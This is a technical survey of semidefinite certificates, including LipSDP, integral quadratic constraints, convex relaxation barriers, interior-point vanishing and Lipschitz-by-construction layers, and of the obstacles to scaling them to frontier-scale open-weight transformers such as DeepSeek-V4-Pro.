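# Whether semidefinite certificates can reach frontier-scale AI models

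## What a semidefinite certificate is, and how large a frontier model is

A semidefinite certificate is a set of numbers that makes a matrix positive or negative semidefinite, which proves a bound on a system's behavior for every input or disturbance in a stated set. Control engineers use these certificates for feedback loops with nonlinear or poorly known parts. Since 2018, researchers have also computed them for neural networks, where the bound usually limits how far a perturbation of the input can move the output. Whether such a proof could cover a frontier model, one of the largest and most capable AI models of the day, depends first on how the proof works and how many parts the model has.

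### Matrices with a sign

A symmetric matrix M is positive semidefinite when vᵀMv is at least zero for every vector v, and negative semidefinite when it is at most zero for every v. Multiplied out, vᵀMv is a sum of squares and products of the entries of v, with coefficients from M. For example, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) gives v₁² − 2v₁v₂ + v₂². This equals (v₁ − v₂)², which is never negative, so the matrix is positive semidefinite. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) gives v₁² + 4v₁v₂ + v₂², which is 6 at v = (1, 1) and −2 at v = (1, −1), so it is neither positive nor negative semidefinite.

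The definition places a condition on infinitely many vectors, but a finite computation can check it, because a symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when none of its eigenvalues is negative. Checking one matrix can therefore prove a statement about every possible input.

Suppose the entries of the matrix depend linearly on some unknowns. Requiring the matrix to be positive (or negative) semidefinite is then a linear matrix inequality, or LMI. The values that satisfy an LMI form a convex set, because the average of two positive semidefinite matrices is also positive semidefinite. A semidefinite program, or SDP, minimizes a linear function of the unknowns over such a set. Because the set is convex, a solver cannot get stuck in a minimum that is only local. The values the solver finds are the certificate. Anyone can put them back into the matrix and check that it is semidefinite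 as required, without trusting or rerunning the solver. If the search fails, the system may well still satisfy the bound but have no certificate of the chosen form.

### From a slope to the LipSDP inequality

Most certificates for neural networks prove a Lipschitz bound, a number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input (both measured by Euclidean length). Suppose a classifier's score for "cat" exceeds its score for "dog" by m, and L is a Lipschitz bound for the difference between the two scores. Then no perturbation shorter than m/L can reverse their order. If L is ten times larger than it needs to be, the guaranteed distance m/L is a tenth of what it could be.

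The simplest bound to compute on a network's Lipschitz constant is a product. The Lipschitz constant of a composition of functions is at most the product of the constants of its parts, a rule stated in the survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026). Each layer of a feedforward network multiplies by a weight matrix, adds a bias and applies an activation function to each entry. The weight matrix stretches a vector by at most its spectral norm, which is its largest singular value. Adding the bias doesn't change the difference between two vectors, and the activation ReLU, max(0, x), has constant 1. The product of the spectral norms is therefore a valid bound, and it takes little computation even for a big network. It is usually far too large, because it assumes that the output each layer stretches most points in exactly the direction that the next layer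 stretches most.

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the product by a semidefinite program that they named LipSDP. The derivation is short. Feed the network two inputs and write Δx for the difference between them. At any one hidden unit, let Δv be the resulting difference in what goes into the activation function and Δz the difference in what comes out. The slope of ReLU is always between 0 and 1, so Δz lies between 0 and Δv, whatever the sign of Δv. In one line:

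Δz · (Δv − Δz) ≥ 0

This is a quadratic constraint, a quadratic inequality that the inputs and outputs of a nonlinear part always satisfy. Tanh and sigmoid also satisfy it, and the proof uses no other property of the activation. *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) describes the general method, which is to replace the activation functions with the constraints they impose. The real network's signals satisfy those constraints, so anything that holds for all signals satisfying them also holds for the network.

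Take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W¹ relu(W⁰x + b⁰) + b¹. It has one quadratic constraint for each hidden unit, with Δv = W⁰Δx. Give unit i a multiplier tᵢ, a nonnegative weight that the solver is free to choose, and add everything up:

S = 2 Σ tᵢ Δzᵢ (Δvᵢ − Δzᵢ)

For any two real inputs S is at least zero. Now suppose that the multipliers make

|Δf|² − L²|Δx|² + S ≤ 0

for all vectors Δx and Δz, including those that no pair of inputs could produce. Then |Δf|² ≤ L²|Δx|² − S ≤ L²|Δx|², and L is a Lipschitz bound. Control theorists call this use of a weighted sum the S-procedure. The left side of the inequality is a quadratic form in Δx and Δz, so the requirement is that its matrix be negative semidefinite:

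```
[ −L² I        W⁰ᵀ T         ]
[  T W⁰     −2T + W¹ᵀ W¹     ]   ⪯ 0
```

Here T is the diagonal matrix of multipliers, and "⪯ 0" means negative semidefinite. This is the LipSDP inequality for one hidden layer. The matrix's entries are linear in L² and T, so finding the smallest L² that satisfies the inequality is an SDP. For a deeper network, the vector lists the changes at the units of every layer, and the matrix gains a block of rows and columns for each layer.

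### Two networks worked by hand

The function relu(x) − relu(x − 1) is 0 for negative x, climbs with slope 1 until x = 1, and stays at 1 from there on. Its true Lipschitz constant is 1. As a network it has W⁰ = (1, 1)ᵀ and W¹ = (1, −1), each with norm √2, so the product of layer norms gives 2. For LipSDP, set both multipliers to 1 and try L = 1:

```
[ −1    1    1 ]
[  1   −1   −1 ]
[  1   −1   −1 ]
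```

This matrix is −vvᵀ for v = (1, −1, −1), and its quadratic form is −(Δx − Δz₁ − Δz₂)², which is never positive. That proves the bound L = 1, and no smaller bound exists. This improves on the product rule because both units receive the same Δx, so Δz₁ and Δz₂ both lie between 0 and Δx, and their difference cannot exceed Δx. The two layer norms, taken separately, don't capture the fact that Δz₁ and Δz₂ have the same sign.

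The second network is relu(x) − relu(−x), which equals x for every x. Its weights are W⁰ = (1, −1)ᵀ and W¹ = (1, −1), and the product of layer norms is again 2. This time LipSDP does no better. With both multipliers at 2 and L = 2 the matrix is

```
[ −4    2   −2 ]
[  2   −3   −1 ]
[ −2   −1   −3 ]
```

with the quadratic form −4(Δx − (Δz₁ − Δz₂)/2)² − 2(Δz₁ + Δz₂)². So 2 is a valid bound. To see that no other multipliers can lower it, take Δx = 1, Δz₁ = 1 and Δz₂ = −1. The input of the first unit rises by 1 and so does its output; the input of the second falls by 1 and so does its output. Each unit meets its own constraint with equality, so S is zero whatever the multipliers, and the network's output moves by 2. The real network can never do this. Both units would have to be active at once, and relu(x) and relu(−x) are never both positive. A list of constraints on single units leaves that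 exclusion out.

A certificate's conservatism is the gap between the bound it proves and the true worst case. Here the bound is too large by a factor of 2, and this error compounds. Ten copies of the second network chained together still compute the function x, with Lipschitz constant 1, but LipSDP applied to the whole chain gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, because the false case above can recur in every copy. Knowing more about the inputs can close the gap. If x is always positive, the second unit is always off, so its slope is exactly 0 and the bound falls to 1. Certificates that hold only in a stated region are often tighter for this reason.

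The theorem is sound when T is diagonal, as in the inequality above. The most accurate version of the original LipSDP also constrained pairs of units, by giving T off-diagonal terms. Those terms assume that Δz₁ − Δz₂ relates to Δv₁ − Δv₂ as the change in one unit's output relates to the change in its input. Pauli, Koch and colleagues disproved this assumption in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020). Suppose the input of one ReLU rises from −1.5 to 0 while the input of another rises from 0 to 1. The first input rises by 0.5 more than the second, but the first output rises by 1 less. If the pairwise term is added to the first worked network, the inequality holds for every positive L, which would prove that a function rising from 0 to 1 is constant. Pauli and colleagues found the same failure in a two-unit tanh network that imitates a cosine. Fazlyab and colleagues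 had reported that their tightest version gave bounds almost equal to a lower bound on the true constant, but that version uses the pairwise terms, so its reported accuracy does not carry over to the corrected program.

Even so, the corrected program is the standard for judging other methods. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as the least conservative method with a polynomial-time guarantee, but far less scalable than the product of norms.

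### Loops, and parts that nobody has modeled

Control engineers want to know whether a loop settles down. Consider one with a single ReLU in it:

xₖ₊₁ = ½xₖ − relu(xₖ)

Run it twice from different starting points. Let Δx be the gap between the runs at one step and Δz the gap at the output of the ReLU, so that the next gap is ½Δx − Δz. Add the quadratic constraint with multiplier 1 to the square of the next gap:

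(½Δx − Δz)² + Δz(Δx − Δz) = ¼Δx²

The second term is never negative, so the square of the gap shrinks to a quarter or less at every step, and the two runs converge. The small-gain test uses only the worst-case gain of each part of a loop and requires the product of those gains to be below 1. The linear part of this loop has gain 2, since a constant input of 1 drives x to −2, and the ReLU has gain 1, so the product is 2 and the test fails. It has to fail because gains don't include sign, so the same two gains also fit the loop xₖ₊₁ = ½xₖ + relu(xₖ), in which any positive x grows by half at each step.

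The inequality has room for a part without any model at all, such as a lag in an actuator. Add its output q to the right side of the loop and suppose only that its gain from x to q is at most ¼. A part with memory can release at one step what it stored earlier, so no constraint need hold at each single step, but a running total does: the sum over time of (1/16)Δx² − Δq² is never negative. That is an integral quadratic constraint, or IQC, a quadratic constraint summed or integrated over time. It enters with its own multiplier, next to the one for the ReLU. Multipliers of 1.5 and 3 suffice here:

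(½Δx − Δz + Δq)² − Δx² + 1.5 Δz(Δx − Δz) + 3((1/16)Δx² − Δq²) ≤ −0.4375 Δx²

Summed over time, this forces the gap to die out, for every unmodeled part with a gain of at most ¼.

*Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) sets up inequalities of this kind for feedback loops controlled by a neural network. Its examples were an inverted pendulum and a car with an uncertain actuator, and the certificate included an ellipsoid of starting states from which the loop provably returns to rest. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) writes the general case as a single LMI. Its unknowns are a matrix that measures the gap between two runs, a multiplier for each unit of the network, a multiplier for each IQC, and the bound itself. According to the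 paper, the LMI grows with the total number of neurons. A small-gain test that reduces the network to one Lipschitz bound can stay the same size however deep the network is, but it discards the coupling between network and plant and can be highly conservative.

### Counting the units of a frontier model

Frontier models are, in practice, transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a vector for each token through a long stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information between tokens, and then a feedforward network processes each token by itself. In a mixture-of-experts model, the feedforward network is made up of many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

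The Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) gives April 24, 2026 as the release date of its V4 models, whose weights anyone can download. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), sets out the architecture of the larger one, V4-Pro, in enough detail for a count. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. There are 61 layers. Each holds 384 routed experts and one shared expert, every expert has 3,072 hidden units, and each token passes through six routed experts and the shared one. The number of nonlinear units per token is therefore

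61 × 7 × 3,072 = 1,311,744

and an input of 1,000 tokens, a page or two of text, brings it to about 1.31 billion. At the million-token inputs for which DeepSeek built the model, the count is about 1.3 trillion. These figures are on the low side, since they leave out the nonlinear steps in attention, in normalization and in the router. They also assume that the router's choices are fixed. A certificate for inputs that could send a token to any expert has to allow for all 385 in every layer, or about 72 million units per token.

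The number of parameters affects the size of the program much less. In the LipSDP matrix, the weights are known numbers that fill in entries. The rows and columns correspond to the input coordinates and the nonlinear units, and the unknowns are the bound and one multiplier per unit. Both worked networks have one input and two units, so their matrices are three by three whatever the weights are. A transformer also applies the same weights to every token, so each additional token adds a set of units with their own signals but no new parameters.

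The two counts are only loosely related in other open models too. The model card of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a still larger open-weight model from 2026, lists 2.8 trillion parameters and 93 layers. One layer has no experts, and the other 92 each route every token to 16 experts of width 3,072. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) tabulates the dimensions of much smaller models, including several from Alibaba's Qwen family.

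| Model | Parameters | Count | Units per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.49 billion | 24 × 4,864 | 116,736 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.19 billion | 36 × 12,288 | 442,368 |
| Qwen 3 30B-A3B | 30.5 billion | 48 × 8 × 768 | 294,912 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 61 × 7 × 3,072 | 1,311,744 |
| Kimi K3 (routed experts only) | 2.8 trillion | 92 × 16 × 3,072 | 4,521,984 |

The 30-billion-parameter Qwen model has a third fewer active units than the 8-billion-parameter one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more than 3,000 times as many parameters as the smallest model in the table, but only 11 times as many units. Having fewer units per parameter is of limited help, because even the smallest model has over 100 million units on a 1,000-token input. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the same input, a full matrix would have about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ entries, roughly a million for every parameter of the model. Many of those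 entries would be zero, but how much running time and memory solvers can save as a result is a separate question.

Architecture is an obstacle as well as size. LipSDP requires slope-restricted activations, but DeepSeek uses SwiGLU units, which don't meet this requirement. Each unit multiplies two numbers computed from the same token, after passing one of them through a smooth relative of ReLU. The slope with respect to one factor therefore depends on the other. DeepSeek clamps the untransformed factor between −10 and 10 and caps the input of the other at 10. Within these limits, the slope can still be about 10, or negative, so the constraint Δz(Δv − Δz) ≥ 0 fails. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) derives different constraints for MaxMin, GroupSort and Householder activations, but none of these is a product of this sort. Attention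 raises a similar difficulty because it multiplies signals by weights that depend on other signals.

The matrix that carries signals past each layer of *DeepSeek-V4* looks closer to what a certificate needs, because its designers limited its spectral norm to at most 1 to keep training stable. But the model computes this matrix from each input, so different inputs produce different matrices. Limiting the norm of each matrix does not by itself limit how far apart the results can be.

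Nobody outside the leading labs can do this count for the strongest models, because the labs rarely publish their models' sizes. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3 ranked third on the benchmarks of the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis, behind two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Open models therefore stand in here for closed ones whose exact sizes are unknown. A full certificate for any of these open models would already need a matrix with hundreds of millions of rows or more for a page or two of text.

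One view is that semidefinite certificates will stay confined to small controllers and components, because the full program grows with every unit and less computationally demanding substitutes give bounds too loose to be useful. The opposing view is that nobody needs to write down the full program, because layers designed to satisfy a known bound, and small certificates combined into larger ones, can extend the guarantees to much larger systems.

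## The case that certificates stay confined to small controllers and components

The usual reason for expecting semidefinite certificates to stay confined to small networks is the amount of computation they require. Solving time grows with roughly the cube of the neuron count, and Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, put the practical limit of full semidefinite verifiers at about 10,000 neurons, even with the best solvers and hardware. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs*, judged that standard solvers need too much memory to run LipSDP on modern networks. Both groups then proposed faster methods, so an argument based only on solver limits may not hold for long.

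A stronger argument comes from complexity theory. Finding a network's exact worst case is intractable, so convex relaxations compute a looser bound instead. Semidefinite relaxations are probably the tightest that any efficient method can guarantee, which makes a replacement that is both fast and tight unlikely. Depth also makes the programs harder to solve, even when they are small. If all of this holds, a certificate for a frontier model would be either infeasible to compute or too loose to matter. Different researchers have defended different steps of this argument, and most claim much less than the whole.

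### Exact worst cases

Deciding whether any input in a given box can push a ReLU network's output above a threshold is NP-complete, a result Katz and colleagues published in 2017 together with their verifier, Reluplex. A violation is easy to confirm, because once we know which units are on and which are off, the network is linear and a linear program settles the question. But an algorithm that always found a violation in polynomial time could solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

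*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a compact version of the proof. It starts from 3SAT, a logic puzzle that asks whether true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy m clauses, each of which requires at least one of three statements about the variables to hold. The network has an input between 0 and 1 for each variable and four ReLUs for each clause. Three each add 1/3 to the output when their statement is true. The fourth subtracts any excess, so a clause contributes 1/3 if one, two or three of its statements hold, and nothing if none does. Fractional inputs such as 0.4 never give a larger output than the best true-or-false assignment. The largest possible output is therefore m/3 if the puzzle has a solution and less if it has none, so an exact verifier would solve every such puzzle.

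Proving that a network is safe means proving that no violation exists, and most complexity theorists believe that statements of this kind do not always have short proofs (the conjecture that NP and coNP differ). If they are right, some safe networks have no certificate of manageable size, semidefinite or otherwise, and searching with more computing power would not produce one.

Lipschitz constants are no easier to compute. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) collects and extends the known results. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard with one hidden layer, and even approximating it within any fixed factor is NP-hard with two. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) had derived a limit on approximation that grows almost in proportion to the size of the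 network, but it assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that one of its models had refuted that hypothesis. If the proof is correct, limits derived from the hypothesis lose their premise, but the NP-hardness results are unaffected because they don't depend on it. Nothing changes in practice either, because Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses.

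All these results concern worst-case networks, and nobody trains a network to encode logic puzzles. Soltanalian showed that the difficulty can survive a little random noise in the weights, using puzzles in which either every clause can hold or at least a tenth must fail. The difference between the two cases grows in proportion to the number of clauses, and so does the total effect of the noise. When the noise on every weight and bias has standard deviation 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005), the right answer for a puzzle with m clauses changes with probability at most e^(−m/8). So no exact verifier can be fast on average over the noise for every starting network, unless randomized algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently. Soltanalian makes no claim about typical trained networks, which are the ones a developer would want to certify.

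A developer can also do without the exact Lipschitz constant. A bound three times too large still certifies a third of the true distance. The hardness of approximation means no efficient method can guarantee a factor of three on every network, but a method could still achieve it on nearly all the networks people use. Froese and colleagues also show that one version of the Lipschitz constant takes polynomial time to compute for input-convex networks, whose output is a convex function of the input. Designers can choose a network because it is easy to certify, and the opposing view depends heavily on them doing this.

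### What relaxations give away

A convex relaxation replaces the set of possible signals in a network with a larger, convex set. For a single ReLU whose input v lies between −2 and 2, the output z follows a bent line. The smallest convex set containing that line is the triangle where z is at least 0, at least v, and at most v/2 + 1.

The trouble starts when several units share inputs. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let the network compute

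relu(x₁ + x₂) + relu(x₁ − x₂)

The largest possible output is 2, but the two triangles together give only the bound x₁ + 2, which is 3 at x₁ = 1. At the input (1, 0), each unit outputs 1, but each triangle allows 1.5. In 2019, Salman and colleagues called this limit a convex relaxation barrier. It applies to bound propagation, the method behind many leading verifiers, which pushes linear upper and lower bounds through a network layer by layer. According to Chiu and colleagues, Salman's group showed that these linear bounds are essentially optimal among methods that treat each neuron separately, provided the perturbations fill a box. Solving the same relaxation more carefully therefore barely tightens the bounds.

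An SDP can do better because it keeps track of products between signals. A ReLU satisfies z² = zv exactly. Write s for the sum of the two outputs in the example and d for their difference. Adding the two equations and doubling gives

s² + d² = 2x₁s + 2x₂d

Since 2x₂d − d² ≤ x₂² ≤ 1, we have s² ≤ 2s + 1, so s ≤ 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The SDP removes more than half of the triangles' error.

The SDP cannot remove the rest of the gap. Its unknown is a matrix that lists the product of every pair of signals. For a real input this matrix has rank one, but the SDP drops that condition because it isn't convex. This lets signals behave like arrows in a plane, with inner products in place of ordinary products. Suppose the constant 1 and x₁ are both unit arrows pointing east, x₂ and d are both unit arrows pointing north, and s is an arrow of length 1 + √2 pointing east. These arrows satisfy every constraint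 of the program and the triangle constraints too, so adding the triangle constraints would not lower the bound. The real network cannot produce this arrangement, because its signals are plain numbers and two nonzero numbers cannot have a product of zero, as perpendicular arrows do.

*SDP-CROWN* also shows how much coupling can matter with many inputs. When perturbations of an image are limited by Euclidean length, they form a ball. Bound propagation encloses this ball in a box whose corners are √n times farther from the center than the ball's surface, where n is the number of inputs. For a color image of 32 by 32 pixels, √n is about 55. On an image classifier with 65,000 neurons, a leading bound-propagation method verified 2.5% of the test images, while the simple product of layer norms verified 47.5%. Chiu and colleagues derived a better linear bound from a small SDP, which adds one parameter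 per layer, and verified 63.5%. So verifiers can get some of the benefit of coupling without solving the full SDP.

*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) extends the barrier to relaxations that constrain several neurons jointly, and calls them "inherently incomplete regardless of the resources allocated". This is among the strongest statements of the pessimistic view, but the same paper gives two ways around the barrier. One is to partition the inputs. In the example, the lines x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ − x₂ = 0 cut the square into four pieces on which the network is linear, so the bound on each piece is exact, but n units can require up to 2ⁿ pieces. The other is to rewrite the network without changing what it computes. For example, the network relu(x) − relu(−x), whose LipSDP bound was twice the true constant, can be rewritten as x, which needs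 no relaxation.

It is unclear how much rewriting a network can help. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proves that every continuous piecewise linear function of one variable has a network that multi-neuron relaxations analyze exactly. A language model has thousands of input coordinates for each token, so this is encouraging only as an existence result. It does show that a loose bound can come from the network used to represent a function rather than from the function itself.

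### Whether a tighter efficient method could exist

Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, give reasons to doubt that anyone will invent a method as fast as an SDP and tighter. Each ReLU has a slope of either 0 or 1, and they define the formal Lipschitz constant as the network's steepest slope over all combinations of these values, including combinations that no input produces. For a network with one hidden layer and a single output, computing this constant means maximizing the norm of the vector Ay over all vectors y of zeros and ones, where the matrix A combines the weights of both layers.

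That is essentially a matrix mixed-norm problem, which theoretical computer scientists had already studied in depth. It is related to Max-Cut, which divides the nodes of a graph into two groups to maximize the number of edges between them. The semidefinite relaxation again replaces numbers with arrows. For perturbations measured by Euclidean length, its answer is at most √(π/2), or about 1.25, times the formal constant. Wang, Prakriya and Jha prove that in this case LipSDP is the dual of the relaxation and gives the same bound. For perturbations measured by the largest change in any one input, the factor is Grothendieck's constant, which is below 1.783.

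Both factors are the best that a polynomial-time method can guarantee, but the proofs use different assumptions. For the Euclidean case, which is LipSDP's, Briët, Regev and Saket showed in 2017 that achieving a better factor is NP-hard, without assuming any further conjecture. For the other case, Raghavendra and Steurer showed the same in 2009, assuming the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which almost all constraints can be met from puzzles in which almost none can. Each constraint in these puzzles links two variables, and the value of one fixes the value of the other.

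OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture on October 6, 2026, with a certificate from the proof checker Lean. According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to get even slightly closer to the true answer than a semidefinite relaxation does. The limit of 1.783 or less therefore now depends only on the standard assumption that P and NP differ.

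No efficient algorithm will close the gap for every network, so the pessimists are right that waiting for a better relaxation won't help in the worst case. But the gap is small. A Euclidean bound that is 1.25 times too large shortens the certified distance by a fifth, and few users would call the resulting certificate useless. If every layer of every network behaved like this problem, looseness would hardly be an objection to semidefinite certificates.

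One reason the result doesn't settle the matter in their favor is that its guarantee compares the SDP with the formal constant, which can be far above the true one. The network relu(x) − relu(x) always outputs 0, so its true constant is 0. Its formal constant is 1, because that calculation treats the two switches as independent even though they always agree. LipSDP also gives 1, because it ignores biases and so must give the same bound for relu(x) − relu(x − 1), which has the same weights and a true constant of 1.

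The other limitation is depth. For networks with more than one hidden layer, Wang, Prakriya and Jha only conjecture that LipSDP and their own program are hard to improve. Wang, Hu and colleagues later wrote that the earlier work had "hinted" that semidefinite programming is likely the optimal polynomial-time method, but for deep networks the evidence is only suggestive.

In experiments for their 2022 paper, Wang, Prakriya and Jha trained networks to classify handwritten digits and used an SDP to bound how fast one class score can change when every pixel may move. They also measured the slope at 200,000 random inputs. The steepest slope they found is a lower limit on the true constant, so dividing the SDP bound by it gives the largest factor by which the bound can exceed that constant.

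| Network | Product of norms | SDP bound | Steepest slope found | SDP too large by at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 16 hidden units | 579 | 185 | 175 | 1.06 times |
| 2 layers, 256 hidden units | 2,697 | 425 | 307 | 1.4 times |
| 8 layers, 64 units per hidden layer | 82 million | 8,327 | 1,131 | 7.4 times |

For the smallest network, trying every setting of the switches also gave 175, so that figure is exact. For the 8-layer network, the SDP bound is almost 10,000 times smaller than the product of norms, but it may still be several times too large. Random inputs can easily miss the steepest point, so the true excess could be much smaller than 7.4. Three networks are too few to establish a trend, but the results are consistent with the gap widening with depth.

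### Loss of strict feasibility in deep networks

Standard SDP solvers move through the interior of the set of allowed solutions. Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, argue that this interior disappears in deep networks, and they call this a "fundamental barrier" to scaling. They also suggest that this problem, rather than heavy computation, may be the real reason leading verifiers seldom use SDPs.

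Like the program in the arrow example, theirs has a matrix of products as its unknown. It is strictly feasible if at least one allowed matrix is positive definite, meaning all its eigenvalues are above zero. Without such a matrix, a solver may be unable to verify that a solution is optimal, and rounding errors can make it return a wrong one.

To measure the effect, the researchers trained classifiers on images of digits and of clothing, with 20 neurons per layer and between 2 and 16 layers. They shrank the images to 5 by 5 pixels to make it practical to use a solver with 512-bit arithmetic, and ran 50 problems per dataset at each depth. For each problem, they computed how large the smallest eigenvalue of an allowed matrix could be. On the digits, this value averaged about 2 × 10⁻⁵ with 2 layers and fell by a factor of 12 to 23 with every two additional layers, to 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ with 8. At 10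 layers it was indistinguishable from zero. The solver completed 98% of the digit problems at 8 layers, 18% at 10, 2% at 12 and none at 16.

The theory that Ueda and colleagues offer only partly explains the effect of depth. A neuron that never switches on can put a zero on the diagonal of the matrix, which then cannot be positive definite. But their proof covers only neurons whose computed upper bound is zero, and they remove those neurons before solving, so the proof does not apply to the problems they solve. A second theorem shows that a single neuron with very small weights limits how large the smallest eigenvalue can be. Deeper networks have more neurons and so are more likely to contain one like that, but the theorem does not imply that the eigenvalue must shrink with depth. The evidence for a depth effect is therefore mainly experimental. The group also tested four networks from earlier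 research, with 2 to 9 layers of 100 neurons, and found eigenvalues near zero regardless of how the networks had been trained. They solved only one problem per network, at ordinary precision.

They then compared five remedies with two earlier semidefinite verifiers, SDP-IP and LayerSDP, on full-resolution digit images. The table gives the share of problems solved at each depth.

| Program | What it changes | 8 layers | 10 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
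|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDP-IP | earlier method | 98% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| LayerSDP | earlier method | 82% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| B-Remove | drops the upper and lower bounds on hidden neurons | 100% | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| ε-SDP | lets each ReLU equation be off by up to 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 78% | 24% |
| D-Scale | rescales the matrix | 88% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| W-Scale | rescales the network's weights | 88% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
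| LeakySDP | widens each ReLU to a region bounded by a leaky ReLU | 82% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

B-Remove solved 88% of the problems that SDP-IP could not, by deleting constraints. Earlier researchers had carried these constraints over from linear programming, where the triangle relaxation needs them, but a semidefinite relaxation does not. On the problems that every method could solve, dropping them loosened the bound only slightly, while ε-SDP loosened it more. Much of the difficulty therefore came from how researchers had written the program. Even so, B-Remove failed on a third of the problems at 16 layers, in networks with only about 320 hidden neurons. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers and over a million units for a single token.

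Some semidefinite certificates do not have this defect. Wang, Prakriya and Jha note that their programs for two-layer networks are always strictly feasible, because the identity matrix is an allowed solution. The LipSDP inequality has strict solutions at any depth. We can construct one by choosing multipliers for the last hidden layer that are large enough to outweigh the output weights, then choosing each earlier layer's multipliers to outweigh those of the layer after it, and then making L large enough to outweigh the first layer's. If the network's weights are large, the multipliers may have to grow by orders of magnitude from the last layer to the first, which causes its own numerical problems.

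A solver that stops short of the optimum may still produce a useful certificate, because any multipliers that satisfy the inequality prove their bound, whether or not a better one exists. Vanishing interiors make good certificates harder to find, but they do not invalidate those a solver finds. Unlike the NP-hardness results, they also depend on the formulation, which researchers can change.

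## The case that restricted architectures and composition reach much larger systems

NP-hardness is a problem for certifying arbitrary networks. The optimistic view is that developers can avoid this problem by training only within a family of networks parameterized so that every member satisfies a matrix inequality. The certified bound then holds by construction, and there is no semidefinite program to solve after training.

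*Neural Networks in the Loop* (Manchester, Wang and Barbara, 2026) reviews networks of this kind for controlling robots and other safety-critical machines, and describes them as having "built-in certification". It says that integral quadratic constraints keep the family expressive and that direct parameterization keeps training efficient. A direct parameterization is a formula that turns any list of real numbers into weights that satisfy the inequality, so gradient descent can change the numbers freely. The alternative is a convex parameterization, which makes the model's parameters, the multipliers and the stability certificate jointly convex, as *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) explains. Training must then still satisfy an LMI at every step. *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (Wang and Manchester, 2023) reports that enforcing such a constraint with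 projections or barrier terms becomes a major bottleneck at only about 1,000 neurons.

### One layer in full

The function x − 2relu(x) equals −|x|. Its slope is 1 for negative x and −1 for positive x, so it never increases the distance between two inputs. If the 2 were a 4, the slope for positive x would be −3, and distances between positive inputs would triple. A layer that subtracts from its input therefore doesn't increase distances as long as it doesn't subtract too much, and a matrix inequality can set the limit when many units act at once.

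Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, study the layer

h(x) = x − 2WT⁻¹σ(Wᵀx + b)

where W is a weight matrix with one column per unit, T is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, and σ is ReLU, tanh or sigmoid. They require WᵀW ≼ T, meaning that T − WᵀW is positive semidefinite. For a given W, this is an LMI with T as the unknown.

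To see that the layer is 1-Lipschitz, feed it two inputs that differ by Δx. The inputs to the activation functions then differ by Δv = WᵀΔx. Write Δz for the difference in the activations' outputs, so that Δh = Δx − 2WT⁻¹Δz. Squaring gives

|Δh|² = |Δx|² − 4ΔvᵀT⁻¹Δz + 4ΔzᵀT⁻¹WᵀWT⁻¹Δz

Because WᵀW ≼ T, replacing WᵀW by T in the last term can only make it larger, and T⁻¹TT⁻¹ is just T⁻¹. Therefore

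|Δh|² ≤ |Δx|² − 4 Σ Δzᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δzᵢ)/Tᵢ

Each product in the sum is the one LipSDP uses, and it is never negative, so |Δh| ≤ |Δx|. In LipSDP's notation, the multiplier of unit i is 2/Tᵢ.

All that remains is to find a T without running a solver. Let M = WᵀW, and set each Tᵢ to the sum of the absolute values in row i of M. For any vector u,

uᵀTu = Σ |Mᵢⱼ| uᵢ² = Σ |Mᵢⱼ| (uᵢ² + uⱼ²)/2 ≥ Σ |Mᵢⱼ| |uᵢuⱼ| ≥ uᵀMu

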